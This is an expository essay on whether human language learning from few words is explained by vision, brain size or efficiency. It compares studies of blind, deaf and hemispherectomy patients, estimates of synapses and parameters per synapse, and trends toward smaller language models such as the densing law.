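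Individuals varied more than the group averages suggest. When participants ranked animals by size, the average rankings of the blind and sighted groups were nearly identical. But the blind participants' agreement with the online sighted group averaged only 50 percent, compared with 81 percent for the sighted participants in the laboratory. For height, the figures were 30 and 62 percent. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People’s Conceptual Representations* notes that both groups ranked elephants and rhinos above bears and cows, but only the sighted judged bears to be larger than cows.

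Blind people did worst on colour, the easiest of the three properties to describe. They should have done best on it if they mainly remembered what sighted people had told them. Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mostly work out an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is and where it lives. A person who knows that bats are flying mammals can infer that they have fur and a shape like a bird's, but not what colour they are.

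In *Sighted people’s language is not helpful for blind individuals’ acquisition*, Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019) replied that what sighted people say doesn't help blind people learn the typical colours of animals. People may seldom mention a colour in conversation, even if it is easy to name. If so, poor results on colour don't rule out learning from descriptions when people give them.

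Later studies have also found the largest differences in knowledge of animals. In *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences*, blind people used gestures less often than sighted people to represent animals and objects too large to handle, but there was no such difference for objects that people can pick up. *Neural specialization for ‘visual’ concepts emerges in the absence of vision* reports that blind and sighted people's similarity judgments matched least well for birds. The paper notes, though, that experts on nature also rely less on appearance than city-dwellers do, so different judgments are not necessarily worse.

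Blind people do much better on questions about why things have the colours they have. A study by Bedny's group at Johns Hopkins University, summarised by the US National Eye Institute (2021), found that people born blind understand that two bananas are likely to be the same colour, and why. They also expect two strawberries to match more often than two cars.

*Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* (Hauptman, Keil and colleagues, 2025) asked 19 blind and 59 sighted adults how many colours various manufactured objects were likely to have. Half of the 60 objects benefit from being colourful, such as a book of fairy tales, and the other half are similar objects that don't, such as an instruction manual. Individual blind participants' answers correlated with those of a sighted reference group at 0.59 on average, compared with 0.72 for sighted participants.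 Blind participants often explained their answers by what the maker was trying to achieve, such as using bright colours to hold a child's attention.

### Early vocabulary

Adults have had decades to make up for anything they missed, but lack of sight appears to slow the start of language. Campbell, Casillas and Bergelson (2024), in *The role of vision in the acquisition of words*, collected parents' reports of the words spoken by 40 blind children aged 7 to 57 months. They excluded children with hearing loss or developmental diagnoses, which often accompany blindness from birth and would have confused the comparison. For each child, they used data on 6,574 sighted children to find the age at which a typical sighted child says as many words. A blind child of 30 months who said 300 words, for example, would match a sighted child of 25 months and count as five months behind.

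On average, the blind children were 7.2 months behind, but they ranged from 11 months ahead to 44.5 months behind, and 19 percent were ahead of the typical sighted child. The delay was larger in older children, although the checklist was designed for children up to 30 months old and may measure older ones less well. At the same vocabulary size, blind and sighted children had similar proportions of nouns, abstract words and words for visible things.

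A shortage of visual data is only one possible reason for the delay. Sight also helps a child work out which object a speaker means. Sighted babies follow a parent's gaze and pointing, and parents name whatever a baby is looking at or holding. Blind babies can't use gaze, and they don't start reaching for objects that make a noise until about 8 to 12 months, much later than sighted babies reach for things they see. A child who misses these cues learns less from each sentence.

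Blind children also don't make up for lack of sight by hearing more speech. *Comparing language input in homes of young blind and sighted children* (Campbell, Righter and colleagues, 2025) compared day-long recordings from 15 blind toddlers and 15 matched sighted ones. The two groups heard similar amounts of speech, in sentences of similar complexity, with about as many words for visible things. The one difference was that the blind children heard slightly more talk about past, future or imaginary events. By adulthood blind people are fluent, and on some tests they process words faster than sighted people. They evidently reach that level without hearing an unusual amount of language, at least in early childhood.

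### Intelligence and memory

The evidence on general intelligence is weaker than the argument implies. Patel states that blind and deaf people have the same general intelligence as everyone else but cites no studies. Gwern claims only that their fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems) often remains normal, and also cites no study. Standard intelligence tests rely partly on pictures and patterns of blocks, so psychologists testing blind people have to use the verbal parts or adapt the rest to touch.

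Gwern also writes that deaf and blind people are much worse at language tasks, but research on blind adults points the other way. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* describes evidence that people born blind may understand grammatically difficult sentences better than sighted people do. Some people would expect a good verbal memory to help, because someone who can't glance back at a page or across a room has to remember more. Better comprehension of difficult sentences doesn't by itself show higher intelligence.

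The participants in these studies aren't typical either. The most common qualification among the blind adults in Bedny and colleagues' study was a master's degree, compared with a bachelor's degree among the sighted. Their results show that a person can reach a high level of education without ever having seen, but not how people born blind do on average, many of whom have other medical conditions or have had poorer schooling. Showing that high competence is possible may still be enough to argue that visual data isn't necessary. If human intelligence required ten text corpora's worth of visual data, nobody born blind should be able to earn a doctorate, but one of the study's blind participants has one.

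### Deaf and deafblind learners

Deafness is a different test because it can cut a child off from language as well as sound. Patel argues that deaf people who communicate only by signing and reading take in far less than 200 million words and still become fully intelligent. But sign languages are complete languages, and a deaf child whose parents sign may see as much language from birth as a hearing child hears. Patel's example therefore doesn't show how little language a person can manage with.

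Many deaf children have hearing parents who don't yet know how to sign, and these children may get little usable language in their first years. *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers* (Campbell, Davis and colleagues, 2025) compared children who learned English or American Sign Language from birth with children who started late. In both languages, those who started late were less likely to produce words. Lack of sound alone can't explain this, since it was also true of signers. More generally, children who get more speech or more sign tend to develop stronger language.

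Blind toddlers who hear normal amounts of speech also start talking late on average, so a delay in early vocabulary doesn't prove lasting harm in either group. But the results on late access are evidence against treating language as just another source of data that a child can do without. Blind children usually become fluent despite losing an enormous number of bits of visual data, while deaf children without early access to sign may struggle to acquire a first language even with full sight.

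Byrnes extends the argument to deafblind people, whom he describes as basically as competent as anyone else. The evidence for this is much weaker. Deafblindness from birth is rare and often comes with other conditions that affect development, so researchers can't easily assemble a group like Bedny's. The most famous deafblind people also lost their sight and hearing after they had begun to learn. Laura Bridgman, who learned to read and finger-spell in Boston in the 1830s and 1840s, fell ill at about two. Helen Keller, who later graduated from Radcliffe College, fell ill at 19 months, when she would already have heard between 2 and 19 million words, according to Frank's bounds.

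Keller then had very little language until a teacher began spelling words into her hand when she was six. Her later mastery of English shows that a long interruption doesn't always prevent fluency, but she was exceptional, had a full-time teacher, and had seen and heard normally for her first 19 months. Touch also gave her far more than the spelled words. She could feel the shape, weight, temperature and movement of objects, as well as a speaker's lips and throat. Her case suggests that a person can learn a great deal from limited sensory input, but it doesn't show how a child would develop with no sight or hearing from birth.

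### What takes the place of sight

One objection to the argument from blindness is that touch and hearing replace what the eyes would have provided, and for some properties they clearly do. *Memory and Representation of Vision-Related Verbs in Early Blind Individuals* calls size and shape "remappable" because people usually learn them by sight but can also learn them by touch. In *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations*, blind participants associated words with touch more strongly than sighted participants did in every category except animals. This fits the finding that blind and sighted people's knowledge differs most for animals.

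If vision supplies nearly all sensory bits, though, this objection supports Patel and Byrnes, because people can then get much of the same knowledge through senses that carry a hundredth as much data. The volume of data therefore matters less than its content. Touch and hearing also can't explain what blind people know about colour, which has no counterpart in either sense.

A stronger objection is that blind people may have more of the brain available for language. In people born blind, the occipital lobe, which handles vision in sighted people, responds to language and takes part in other higher mental functions. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* suggests that this gives blind people extra processing resources, which may explain why they understand difficult sentences well. *Neuronal populations in the occipital cortex of the blind* found that activity in this part of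 the brain synchronized with the rhythm of speech.

A blind person therefore has less data than a sighted person (a smaller D in the Chinchilla formula), but may have a larger share of parameters (N) available for language and reasoning. The extra capacity could offset some of the loss from missing data. This leaves open whether a brain of fixed size, with no spare region to reuse, would do as well without vision.

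Blind people may also benefit indirectly from visual data, because the language they hear from sighted people reflects what those people have seen. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018), in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, found that people blind from an early age judge red to be heavier than yellow, as sighted people do, though less strongly. They had never seen either colour, so they may have learned the association from language. A blind person would presumably know much less about colour in a society where nobody had ever seen.

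But a text-only language model gets the same benefit, since sighted people wrote nearly all of its text, and it gets a hundred thousand times more of their language than a blind person does. Learning from what sighted people say can explain how a blind person knows that strawberries are red, but not why that person needed so much less language than the model to become competent.

Blind people show that human competence doesn't depend on a huge volume of visual data, but not that it could come from words alone, a limit that supporters of the argument from blindness tend to overlook. Even if vision makes up 99 percent of sensory data, the other senses would still deliver about 2.4 × 10^13 bits by the age of 12. That is a seventh of Knoche's text corpus and about 45,000 times the information in 100 million words, at the same 4 bits per token. Most of this data is surely as redundant as visual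 data, but a blind child also handles objects, moves around, and learns what happens when a cup falls off a table, which no text-only model can do.

### Networks with and without sight

Text-only models are the closest example of a learner that has only words, and they learn a surprising amount about how things look. Hauptman and colleagues review earlier research reporting that these models can identify the colours of common objects, place red closer to orange than to green, and produce rough drawings of shapes.

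Hauptman's team asked a text-only version of GPT-4 the same questions about colourful objects as their human participants. Like the humans, it assigned more colours to the fairy-tale book than to the instruction manual. Its answers correlated with those of individual blind and sighted participants at about 0.5 on average. This was somewhat lower than the correlation of 0.59 between the blind participants and the sighted reference group. When asked to explain its answer about manuals, GPT-4 used the phrase "most I've seen".

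A finer comparison measured how much the two objects in each pair of similar objects differed in their number of colours. GPT-4's differences correlated with the blind group's at 0.60 but with the sighted group's at only 0.23, which was not statistically significant. The blind and sighted groups correlated at 0.51. GPT-4's judgments were therefore closer to those of people who had learned about colour from language than to those of people who had seen it. GPT-4 was trained on far more text than any blind participant could encounter in a lifetime, yet it matched sighted judgments less well than the blind participants did. The comparison covers only one model and 60 objects, and blind people also learn from their bodies and conversations, but it gives no sign that language models need so much text because they lack eyesight.

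In 2024, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a network on 61 hours of video and sound from a camera that one child wore at intervals between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The footage covered only about 1 percent of the child's waking hours. Scientific American reported that the network learned to match words to images without any built-in assumptions about how words work. Given a word such as "ball" and four pictures, it chose the right picture about 62 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing.

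This shows that a modest amount of ordinary experience contains enough information to connect some common nouns with the things they name. The network learned far less language than a two-year-old, who understands about 300 words according to Scientific American, and it did not have to produce or understand sentences. Emin Orhan and Brenden Lake, who worked with Vong, trained networks on about 200 hours of video from a single child, without any words. On tests of visual recognition, their best networks averaged about 70 percent of the performance of a strong network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Results were less encouraging with BabyView, a later collection of more than 800 hours of higher-quality video from several families. Networks improved with more of this video but still did worse than networks trained on curated data, especially at vision.

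Adding pictures has not so far sharply reduced the amount of text a network needs, as it should if sight were the reason that children need so few words. Gwern observes that training on several kinds of data at once is useful but has not much changed the exponents of scaling laws. Training on robot data has not noticeably improved other abilities, while robots have gained a lot from models trained on text. In 2024 the BabyLM challenge added a category in which entrants could train on images as well as text, and no entry beat the simple models the organisers supplied for comparison.

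## How many parameters a brain has

If eyesight doesn't explain how people learn from so few words, the size of the brain might. Testing that idea requires an estimate of the brain's size, and the usual figure of 100 trillion synapses is only a round number. Anatomists have counted synapses directly, but in very few brains. The number of parameters each synapse is equivalent to is far less certain, with estimates ranging from less than one to several thousand.

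### Neurons

For decades, textbooks said that the brain has 100 billion neurons, though apparently no one had counted them. The present figure of 86 billion comes from a method called the isotropic fractionator. As *All brains are made of this* describes, researchers break up the tissue in a detergent that destroys the cells' outer membranes but leaves their nuclei whole. The nuclei float in a known volume of liquid, so researchers can estimate the total by counting the nuclei in a small sample. A stain for a protein found in most neurons distinguishes them from other cells.

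Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, points out that the figure of 86 billion neurons rests on four brains, all from men aged 50 to 71, with counts between 79 and 95 billion. With so few brains, the 95 percent confidence interval for the male average runs from 73 to 99 billion. The only other whole-brain count Goriely found, in five elderly women, gave 62 to 72 billion, and nobody has explained the difference. Lent (2025), in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*, defends the original figure.

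This dispute hardly matters for a comparison with neural networks, because neurons differ enormously in how many connections they have. About 69 billion of the 86 billion are in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain best known for coordinating movement. Nearly all of these are tiny granule cells. Human granule cells have only three dendrites, the branches that receive signals, according to *The spiny relationship between parallel fibers, climbing fibers, and Purkinje cells* (Masoli, Rizza and colleagues, 2025). The cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer that handles most language and reasoning, has about 16 billion neurons, or 19 percent of the total, according to *The uniqueness of the human brain*, though the averages in three separate studies range from 10 to 21 billion.

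### Synapses

*Total regional and global number of synapses in the human brain neocortex* (2001) reports an average of 164 trillion synapses in the neocortex of five young men who had died, with a standard deviation of 17 percent between brains. Anatomists estimated the volume of the neocortex, which makes up nearly all of the cerebral cortex, and multiplied it by the density of synapses in small blocks of tissue from four regions. They counted the synapses with an electron microscope because synapses are too small for an ordinary one. *Aging and the human neocortex* gives a total of about 150 trillion. Either figure works out at roughly 10,000 synapses per cortical neuron, ten times the 1,000 that some rough calculations of brain size assume.

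Nobody has made a comparable count for the rest of the brain. AI Impacts' *Scale of the Human Brain* estimates the total from the neocortex, which takes up about 80 percent of the brain's volume but uses only 44 percent of its energy. If the number of synapses is proportional to volume, the whole brain has 1.3 times as many as the neocortex, and if it is proportional to energy use, 2.3 times as many. The paper starts from a slightly lower neocortical count of 140 trillion, which gives a total of 180 to 320 trillion.

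The lower end is more likely, because the cerebellum adds little. Its most heavily connected neurons, the Purkinje cells, have 300,000 to 500,000 synapses each in humans, according to Masoli and colleagues, about half of earlier estimates. There are perhaps 15 to 30 million Purkinje cells, so together they have between 5 and 15 trillion synapses. The inputs to all the granule cells add only a fraction of a trillion. The rest of the brain, outside the cortex and cerebellum, has fewer than a billion neurons, so a total of around 200 trillion synapses seems reasonable.

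Many writers still give a range of 100 trillion to a quadrillion (10^14 to 10^15) synapses. AI Impacts traced the higher figures and found little support for them. One website gave the quadrillion without a source. Wikipedia's 700 trillion came from multiplying 100 billion neurons by 7,000 synapses each, but 7,000 was an average for the neocortex, and most of the brain's neurons are granule cells with only a few synapses each. Young children do have more synapses than adults, and some sources give a figure of a quadrillion at age three. If that is roughly right, the brain has the most synapses when a child is learning a first language.

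If an adult brain has 200 trillion synapses, it has 40 times as many synapses as a frontier model has parameters, using Patel's estimate of 5 trillion parameters. The round number of 100 trillion synapses gives a ratio of 20.

### The share that serves language

Most of the brain does things that a chatbot doesn't need to do, such as keeping the body balanced. Vision alone takes up about 30 percent of the cortex, so dividing the whole brain's parameter count by the whole model's exaggerates the difference.

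The narrowest reasonable count includes only the two regions that neurologists have long linked with language, Broca's area and Wernicke's area. Anatomists divide the cortex of each hemisphere into roughly 50 areas, and these two regions cover about 3 of them. In most people they are only in the left hemisphere, so they make up about 3 percent of the whole cortex if all areas are the same size. Three percent of 164 trillion synapses is about 5 trillion, almost exactly Patel's figure for a frontier model.

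But this share is surely too small for the comparison. A person who explains a tax rule or debugs a program also uses memory and reasoning that depend on other parts of the cortex, and the model's 5 trillion parameters have to support those abilities too. If half of the neocortex contributes to what a language model does, the human share is about 80 trillion synapses, or 16 times the model's parameter count. Nobody has a good way to choose between 3 percent and 50 percent.

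### What one synapse is worth

The number of parameters a synapse is worth depends on how many separate values learning can adjust in it. The best-known argument that there are many comes from an attempt to imitate a single neuron. In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020) fed random patterns of input to a detailed computer simulation of a large neuron from a rat's cortex. They then trained artificial networks to predict, millisecond by millisecond, when the simulated neuron would fire.

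A network with one hidden unit could easily imitate a textbook neuron, which just adds up its inputs and fires when the total passes a threshold. Imitating the realistic neuron took seven layers with 128 channels each. Quanta Magazine's *How Computationally Complex Is a Single Neuron* (2021) gives the range in the final study as five to eight layers. Most of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors, molecules at the synapse whose effect depends on activity at neighbouring synapses. The effect of an input therefore depends on where on the neuron it arrives and what else arrives nearby.

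That network had about 10 million parameters for a neuron with 1,278 inputs, or nearly 8,000 per input. If every synapse in a brain required that many, the brain would have more than a quintillion parameters. But Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023), in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, suspected that the convolutional network was poorly suited to modeling a neuron. They designed a network that resembles a neuron more closely, with about 20 internal memories that fade at different speeds, and trained it on the same simulated data.

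| Network imitating the same neuron | Parameters | Parameters per input |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network of Beniaguev and colleagues | about 10 million | 7,800 |
| LSTM, an older general-purpose design | 266,000 | 208 |
| Leaky memory neuron of Spieler and colleagues | 53,000 | 41 |
| The same, with inputs grouped by branch | 8,000 | 6 |

All four models predicted the neuron's firing about equally well. The number of parameters per synapse fell by a factor of more than a thousand although the neuron was the same, so the original figure mostly measured how badly one kind of network suits the task. The model in the last row did best because it first adds up neighbouring inputs, much as a real dendrite does.

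Even six is probably too high. Most of those 8,000 numbers describe how this type of neuron works. The animal doesn't have to learn them, and they are much the same in every neuron of the type, so they would only need to be counted once per type. Some evidence suggests that experience also changes how strongly whole branches respond, which would add adjustable values, but far fewer than one per synapse.

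Much of the detail may also have no useful function. Byrnes compares the neuron to a transistor, which engineers describe with a 22-parameter physical model even though it acts as a switch in a computer. A network would need far more than one parameter to reproduce every fluctuation in the transistor's voltage, but this would not mean that the computer was more powerful. Conversely, it might take many real neurons to reproduce one artificial unit's multiplication to several decimal places.

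There are reasons to put the value below one. Synapses are noisy, and a signal that reaches one often fails to release any transmitter, so a synapse can't store a finely graded number. In 2015, Bartol and colleagues estimated how finely graded it can be, using a reconstruction of tissue from a rat's hippocampus, a region important for memory. They looked for places where one nerve fibre made two synapses on the same dendrite. Such a pair has had the same history of signals, so any difference in size should be noise. The differences were small enough that about 26 sizes could be told apart, which is 4.7 bits (2^4.7 ≈ 26). A 2024 analysis by some of the same researchers gave 4.1 to 4.6 bits.

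Developers usually store a parameter in 16 bits during training, but they can often compress a finished model to 4 bits per parameter with little loss. So in storage alone, a synapse holds about as much as one compressed parameter. Olin-Ammentorp (2025), in *More than MACs*, multiplies 4.7 bits per synapse by the conventional range of synapse counts and gets 59 to 590 terabytes for the whole brain. With 200 trillion synapses, the total is about 118 terabytes. These are upper limits, because differences in synapse size that are visible under a microscope may not affect the neuron.

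Artificial networks can also use the same parameter in many places. Transformers apply the same parameters to every token in the text. A convolutional network for images learns a small filter, say nine numbers that respond to a vertical edge, and applies it at every position in the picture. The visual cortex needs a separate set of synapses for each part of the visual field, so detecting edges at 10,000 positions takes 90,000 synapses where the convolutional network uses nine parameters. Counting all 90,000 as parameters overstates what the brain has learned, although the early visual areas where this matters most hold only a few percent of the brain's synapses.

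One parameter per synapse is therefore a defensible working estimate, though the true value could be several times higher or lower. Little evidence remains for thousands of parameters per synapse.

### What people retain

The number of synapses a brain has may be very different from the number it needs. One way to estimate the need is to measure how much people remember. The psychologist Thomas Landauer tried several methods in 1986. In one, people read a passage and then guessed missing words in it, and Landauer compared their guesses with those of people who hadn't read it. He expressed the improvement in bits to measure how much the readers had retained. He estimated that people added only one or two bits a second to memory while reading text or looking at pictures, and that the total over a lifetime was roughly 10^9 bits, or 125 megabytes.

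Dividing that by 200 trillion synapses gives one bit for every 200,000 synapses. Bartol's measurement implies that those 200,000 synapses could store 940,000 bits, so the brain would have nearly a million times the storage its memories require. A language model, by comparison, can memorize a few bits per parameter.

Human behaviour suggests a similarly small number. Olin-Ammentorp cites work by Zheng and Meister which found that it carries only about ten bits per second, whether people are talking, playing video games or solving a Rubik's cube. Eighty years of waking life at that rate comes to 1.7 × 10^10 bits, or about 2 gigabytes. Even if the person never repeated anything, that is one bit for every 12,000 synapses.

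Neither figure measures how many parameters a person needs. Landauer counted what people could recognise or recall, which leaves out most skills. Riding a bicycle or picking out a friend's face in a crowd takes a great deal of learning that no test of missing words would reveal. The figure of ten bits a second also describes only behaviour that happened. A complete record of a chess player's moves would fit in a small file, but that record wouldn't be enough to play the next game. A brain needs to store much more than a record of what the person did, because it must also be able to respond sensibly to situations that never came up.

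To fill the gap, though, skills would have to take up hundreds of thousands of times as much room as memories. The brain can't be filling it with raw experience, and must discard nearly all of what comes in. By the earlier estimate, a 12-year-old's eyes have already delivered 2.4 × 10^15 bits, more than twice what all the synapses could hold.

### People with half a cortex

Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect one hemisphere of a child's brain to stop severe epilepsy. Losing half of the cortex in childhood often isn't catastrophic, which suggests that people don't need all their synapses.

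Pulsifer and colleagues (2004) followed 71 children who had had the operation. Of the 53 who took intelligence tests both before and after it, 34 changed by less than 15 points, 8 gained more than that and 11 lost more. Many had scored far below average before surgery because the disease had already damaged the brain, and the operation mostly didn't change their scores much. The removed hemisphere may have been contributing little, or even disrupting the other one.

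In 1997, Vargha-Khadem and colleagues described a boy called Alex, who had hardly spoken by the age of eight and a half, when surgeons removed the cortex of his left hemisphere, which normally handles language. He began to talk after he turned nine, and by 15 he spoke clearly in well-formed sentences, with language at about the level of an eight- to ten-year-old. Adults who lose the left hemisphere usually lose most of their language. The right hemisphere evidently has room for language, but it has to take over early enough.

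Granovetter, Behrmann and colleagues (2022) tested recognition of faces, which normally depends more on the right hemisphere, and of written words, which depends more on the left. They compared about 40 patients who had kept only one hemisphere, with a median age of nearly 17, with matched controls. The patients averaged above 80 percent correct on both tasks, regardless of which hemisphere they had kept, but did significantly worse than the controls. One hemisphere can therefore learn both skills, though neither as well as two hemispheres can.

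In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, Gwern treats cases like these as signs that brains are hugely over-parameterized, and adds that brain injuries tend to damage particular abilities rather than general intelligence. But half a neocortex still has about 80 trillion synapses, 16 times Patel's figure for a frontier model, so managing with half doesn't show that anyone could manage with as few synapses as a frontier model has parameters.

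The Chinchilla formula also suggests that halving a very large network should do little harm. With the 2024 constants, a transformer of 200 trillion parameters would have a size penalty of about 0.0051, and one of 100 trillion about 0.0065, a negligible difference beside a total loss of nearly 2. Nobody has fitted the formula to brains, but any learner with such sharply diminishing returns could lose half its parameters with little effect, so the lost ones would seem unnecessary even if each had helped a little.

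### Bigger brains and smaller ones

The same reasoning fits the weak connection between brain size and intelligence. Pietschnig and colleagues (2015) combined 88 studies with more than 8,000 people and found a correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and intelligence test scores, so volume accounts for about 6 percent of the variation in scores. By the Chinchilla exponent, 10 percent more synapses would lower a brain's size penalty by only 3 percent. Volume is also a rough measure of synapse count, since brains contain blood vessels, insulation and supporting cells.

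Comparisons between species cover a much wider range of brain sizes, but the brains also differ in design. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reports that an African elephant has 257 billion neurons, three times as many as a person, but that 97.5 percent of them are in the cerebellum. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* estimates that people have more cortical neurons than elephants and whales do, with 12 to 16 billion compared to 6 to 11 billion.

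Birds, which look like the best evidence that a small brain can be enough, show only that weight is a bad measure of capacity. Gwern draws a stronger conclusion from them. Ravens and parrots solve problems about as well as some monkeys and apes, with brains the size of a walnut, but their neurons are packed very tightly. In 2016 Olkowicz and colleagues found about 1.9 billion neurons in the part of a macaw's forebrain that corresponds to the cortex, slightly more than in the cortex of a macaque monkey, whose brain is four times as heavy. A macaw still has only about an eighth as many of these neurons as a person, so its intelligence is impressive for its size, but nobody knows how many synapses those neurons have.

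Gwern also mentions that dragonflies intercept their prey using just 16 neurons, and that chimpanzees seem to rival some people in ingenuity with brains less than a third the size of a human's. But interception is a single task, and evolution largely built it in. The chimpanzee is a stronger example, though no chimpanzee has learned to speak or sign as a child does, even when raised in a human home. Language may depend on the human brain's extra size, or on some other feature that has little to do with size.

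Evidence linking brain size or neuron count to cognition is mixed even within a species. *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues* reports that guppies bred for larger brains do better on cognitive tests, while a study of laboratory mice found no such link. In people, estimated neuron numbers have a moderate effect that differs between the sexes.

### Waste or necessity

All of this fits the view that brains waste most of their parameters. People retain little and can often grow up with half a cortex, and a large difference in brain size between two people usually comes with only a small difference in ability. On this view, an engineer who knew what a brain had learned could store it in a far smaller network.

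The brain's energy use is a reason to doubt that most of the cortex does nothing. Olin-Ammentorp puts the brain's consumption at about 20 of the body's 100 watts. If most of the cortex did nothing, an animal born with less of it would need less food and should have had more descendants. Evolution doesn't remove every inefficiency, but it has had a long time to remove one this large.

The brain may need the extra synapses because its parts are slow and unreliable. An average neuron fires less than once a second, while a chip performs billions of operations in that time and can reuse the same parameters for the next token. People can recognise an object in about 150 milliseconds, which leaves time for perhaps 15 neurons to fire one after another. To answer that quickly, a brain must do most of its work in parallel, with separate synapses for each part of the job. Noise further increases the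 number of synapses needed. If errors at different synapses are independent, averaging over n of them divides the error by the square root of n, so a signal ten times as precise takes a hundred times as many synapses, while a network on a chip needs no such copies.

Or the synapses may be useful during learning, if a larger network learns more from each experience. In that case, an adult could have far more synapses than it takes to store what they know, even though a smaller brain could not have learned it all from one childhood's experience. The surgical cases come closest to testing this, since those children had to learn with half the cortex. But their brains were diseased, and no study has measured whether they needed more words than other children to learn the same amount.

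## How few parameters a network needs

The size of a trained network gives some idea of how many parameters are needed to perform a skill once it has been learned, regardless of how large a brain must be to learn it from one childhood's experience. The number of parameters depends on the task, and for many tasks it has fallen quickly since 2020.

### Millidge's puzzle

In *The surprising parameter efficiency of vision models* (2023), AI researcher Beren Millidge pointed out that image and audio networks were surprisingly small. Stable Diffusion, which turns a written description into an image, had 890 million parameters, yet Millidge thought it surpassed almost anyone's mental imagery. OpenAI's Whisper transcribed speech almost flawlessly with 1.6 billion. Language models seemed to need far more parameters. Those with 1 to 10 billion wrote clearly worse than people, and even GPT-3, with 175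 billion, did not fully match them.

Millidge estimated that the visual cortex has about 100 billion parameters, roughly a hundred times as many as Stable Diffusion. But vision takes up about 30 percent of the cortex, or some 50 trillion synapses. Counting each synapse as one parameter gives the visual cortex more than 50,000 times as many parameters as Stable Diffusion.

Millidge found it most plausible that the comparison is unfair, because the visual cortex also has to follow moving objects, combine the views from two eyes, and repeat its edge detectors across the visual field. Another possibility was that Stable Diffusion saves parameters by running the same network many times for each picture, removing a little noise on every pass. The brain often has to recognise an object in a single pass.

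Millidge's other two explanations concerned language models. One was that GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, might already have had human-level ability, but spread thinly over everything on the internet. The other was that developers might be training language models so badly that the same ability could fit into a network ten or a hundred times smaller. Millidge thought a hundredfold reduction unlikely.

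A year later, Millidge concluded that bad training was the explanation. By then, models with 7 billion parameters or fewer were outperforming GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained on fewer than three tokens per parameter, compared with 20 for Chinchilla. Millidge now thought that human-level vision and hearing took 1 to 10 billion parameters, and that language models with 70 billion covered most of the range of human ability. Image generators had meanwhile grown (FLUX.1, from 2024, has 12 billion parameters), so the two kinds of network were getting closer in size.

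All of these networks learned from at least as much data as a person gets. Millidge estimates that a person seeing ten images a second would need about ten years to see Stable Diffusion's 2 billion training images, which are far more varied than what a child sees in that time. OpenAI trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of recordings, about 12 times as many hours as a 12-year-old has been awake.

### The densing law

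Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, measured how quickly language models of a given ability were shrinking. They define a model's capability density as

ρ = N̂(S) / N

where N is the number of parameters the model has, S is its test score, and N̂(S) is the number a standard reference model would need to get the same score. A model with 4 billion parameters that does as well as a reference model with 12 billion has a density of 3.

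To find N̂, they trained six small transformers with 5 million to 800 million parameters on 10 to 60 tokens per parameter. They fitted a formula much like Chinchilla's to the loss on the correct answers to test questions. Networks this small mostly score no better than guessing, so the team used larger, well-trained models to relate loss to test score. The tests covered general knowledge, logic, mathematics and programming.

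Among 29 open-weight models, the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months. The original Llama, released in February 2023, had a density below 0.1, while Gemma-2-9B and MiniCPM-3-4B reached 3 the following year. The journal version covers 51 models up to April 2025 and gives a doubling time of 3.5 months, according to *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"* from Tsinghua University. At that rate, the network needed for a given score shrinks almost elevenfold every year. The trend can't continue for long, because within six years a network of about 640,000 parameters would have to do everything a trillion-parameter model can do now.

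A model's density also rises when it is trained on more data. The reference model is always trained on 1 trillion tokens, while developers have trained newer models on many times that. By the Chinchilla formula with its 2024 constants, a transformer with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens reaches the same loss as one with 23 billion parameters and 1 trillion tokens. The smaller model would have a density of 2.9 without any improvement in its design or the quality of its text. Xiao and colleagues attribute most of the growth in density to more and better training data, noting that Meta used 1.4 trillion tokens for the first Llama and 15 trillion for Llama 3.

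They also warn that test questions may have leaked into training data and that some developers tune their models to the standard tests. Several of the researchers work at ModelBest, whose MiniCPM models do well on this measure.

### Small models that match much larger ones

*CyberCertBench* (2026) found that Alibaba's Qwen3 14B scored almost as well as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on questions from professional cybersecurity exams, though the Llama model has almost thirty times as many parameters. The two also do about equally well on general tests. The scores below, in percent, are for the pretrained models and come from technical reports by Alibaba and DeepSeek, whose test settings may differ slightly.

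| | Qwen3 14B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Released | April 2025 | July 2024 |
| Parameters | 14 billion | 405 billion |
| Training tokens | 36 trillion | 15.6 trillion |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 81 | 84 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 62 | 49 |

Non-specialists recruited online by MMLU's creators averaged 34.5 percent on the test, and the creators estimated that experts answering in their own fields would get about 90. A network with 14 billion parameters therefore scores well above an ordinary person on this test and somewhat below a panel of experts. But Alibaba trained it on roughly 2,500 tokens per parameter, more than a hundred times Chinchilla's ratio.

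The most striking recent example is MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B, a 15-billion-parameter model released at the start of December 2026. Sina's *刚刚，面壁智能开源端侧新王炸！2.5B 的速度，IMO & CMO 金牌的脑子* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes it as small enough for a phone. It reached gold-medal level on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 123 out of 126 on the 2026 Chinese Mathematical Olympiad. In July 2025, an advanced version of Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 out of 42 at the International Olympiad, enough for gold. Google hasn't published that model's size, but it was almost certainly many times larger than MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B.

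Olympiad problems are a narrow test, and MiniCPM5 is much less impressive on broader ones. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, gives it 11 on a general index of AI ability. Meta's Muse Glimmer, which has 30 billion parameters, scores 6, and K2 Horizon, which has 36 billion, scores 14.

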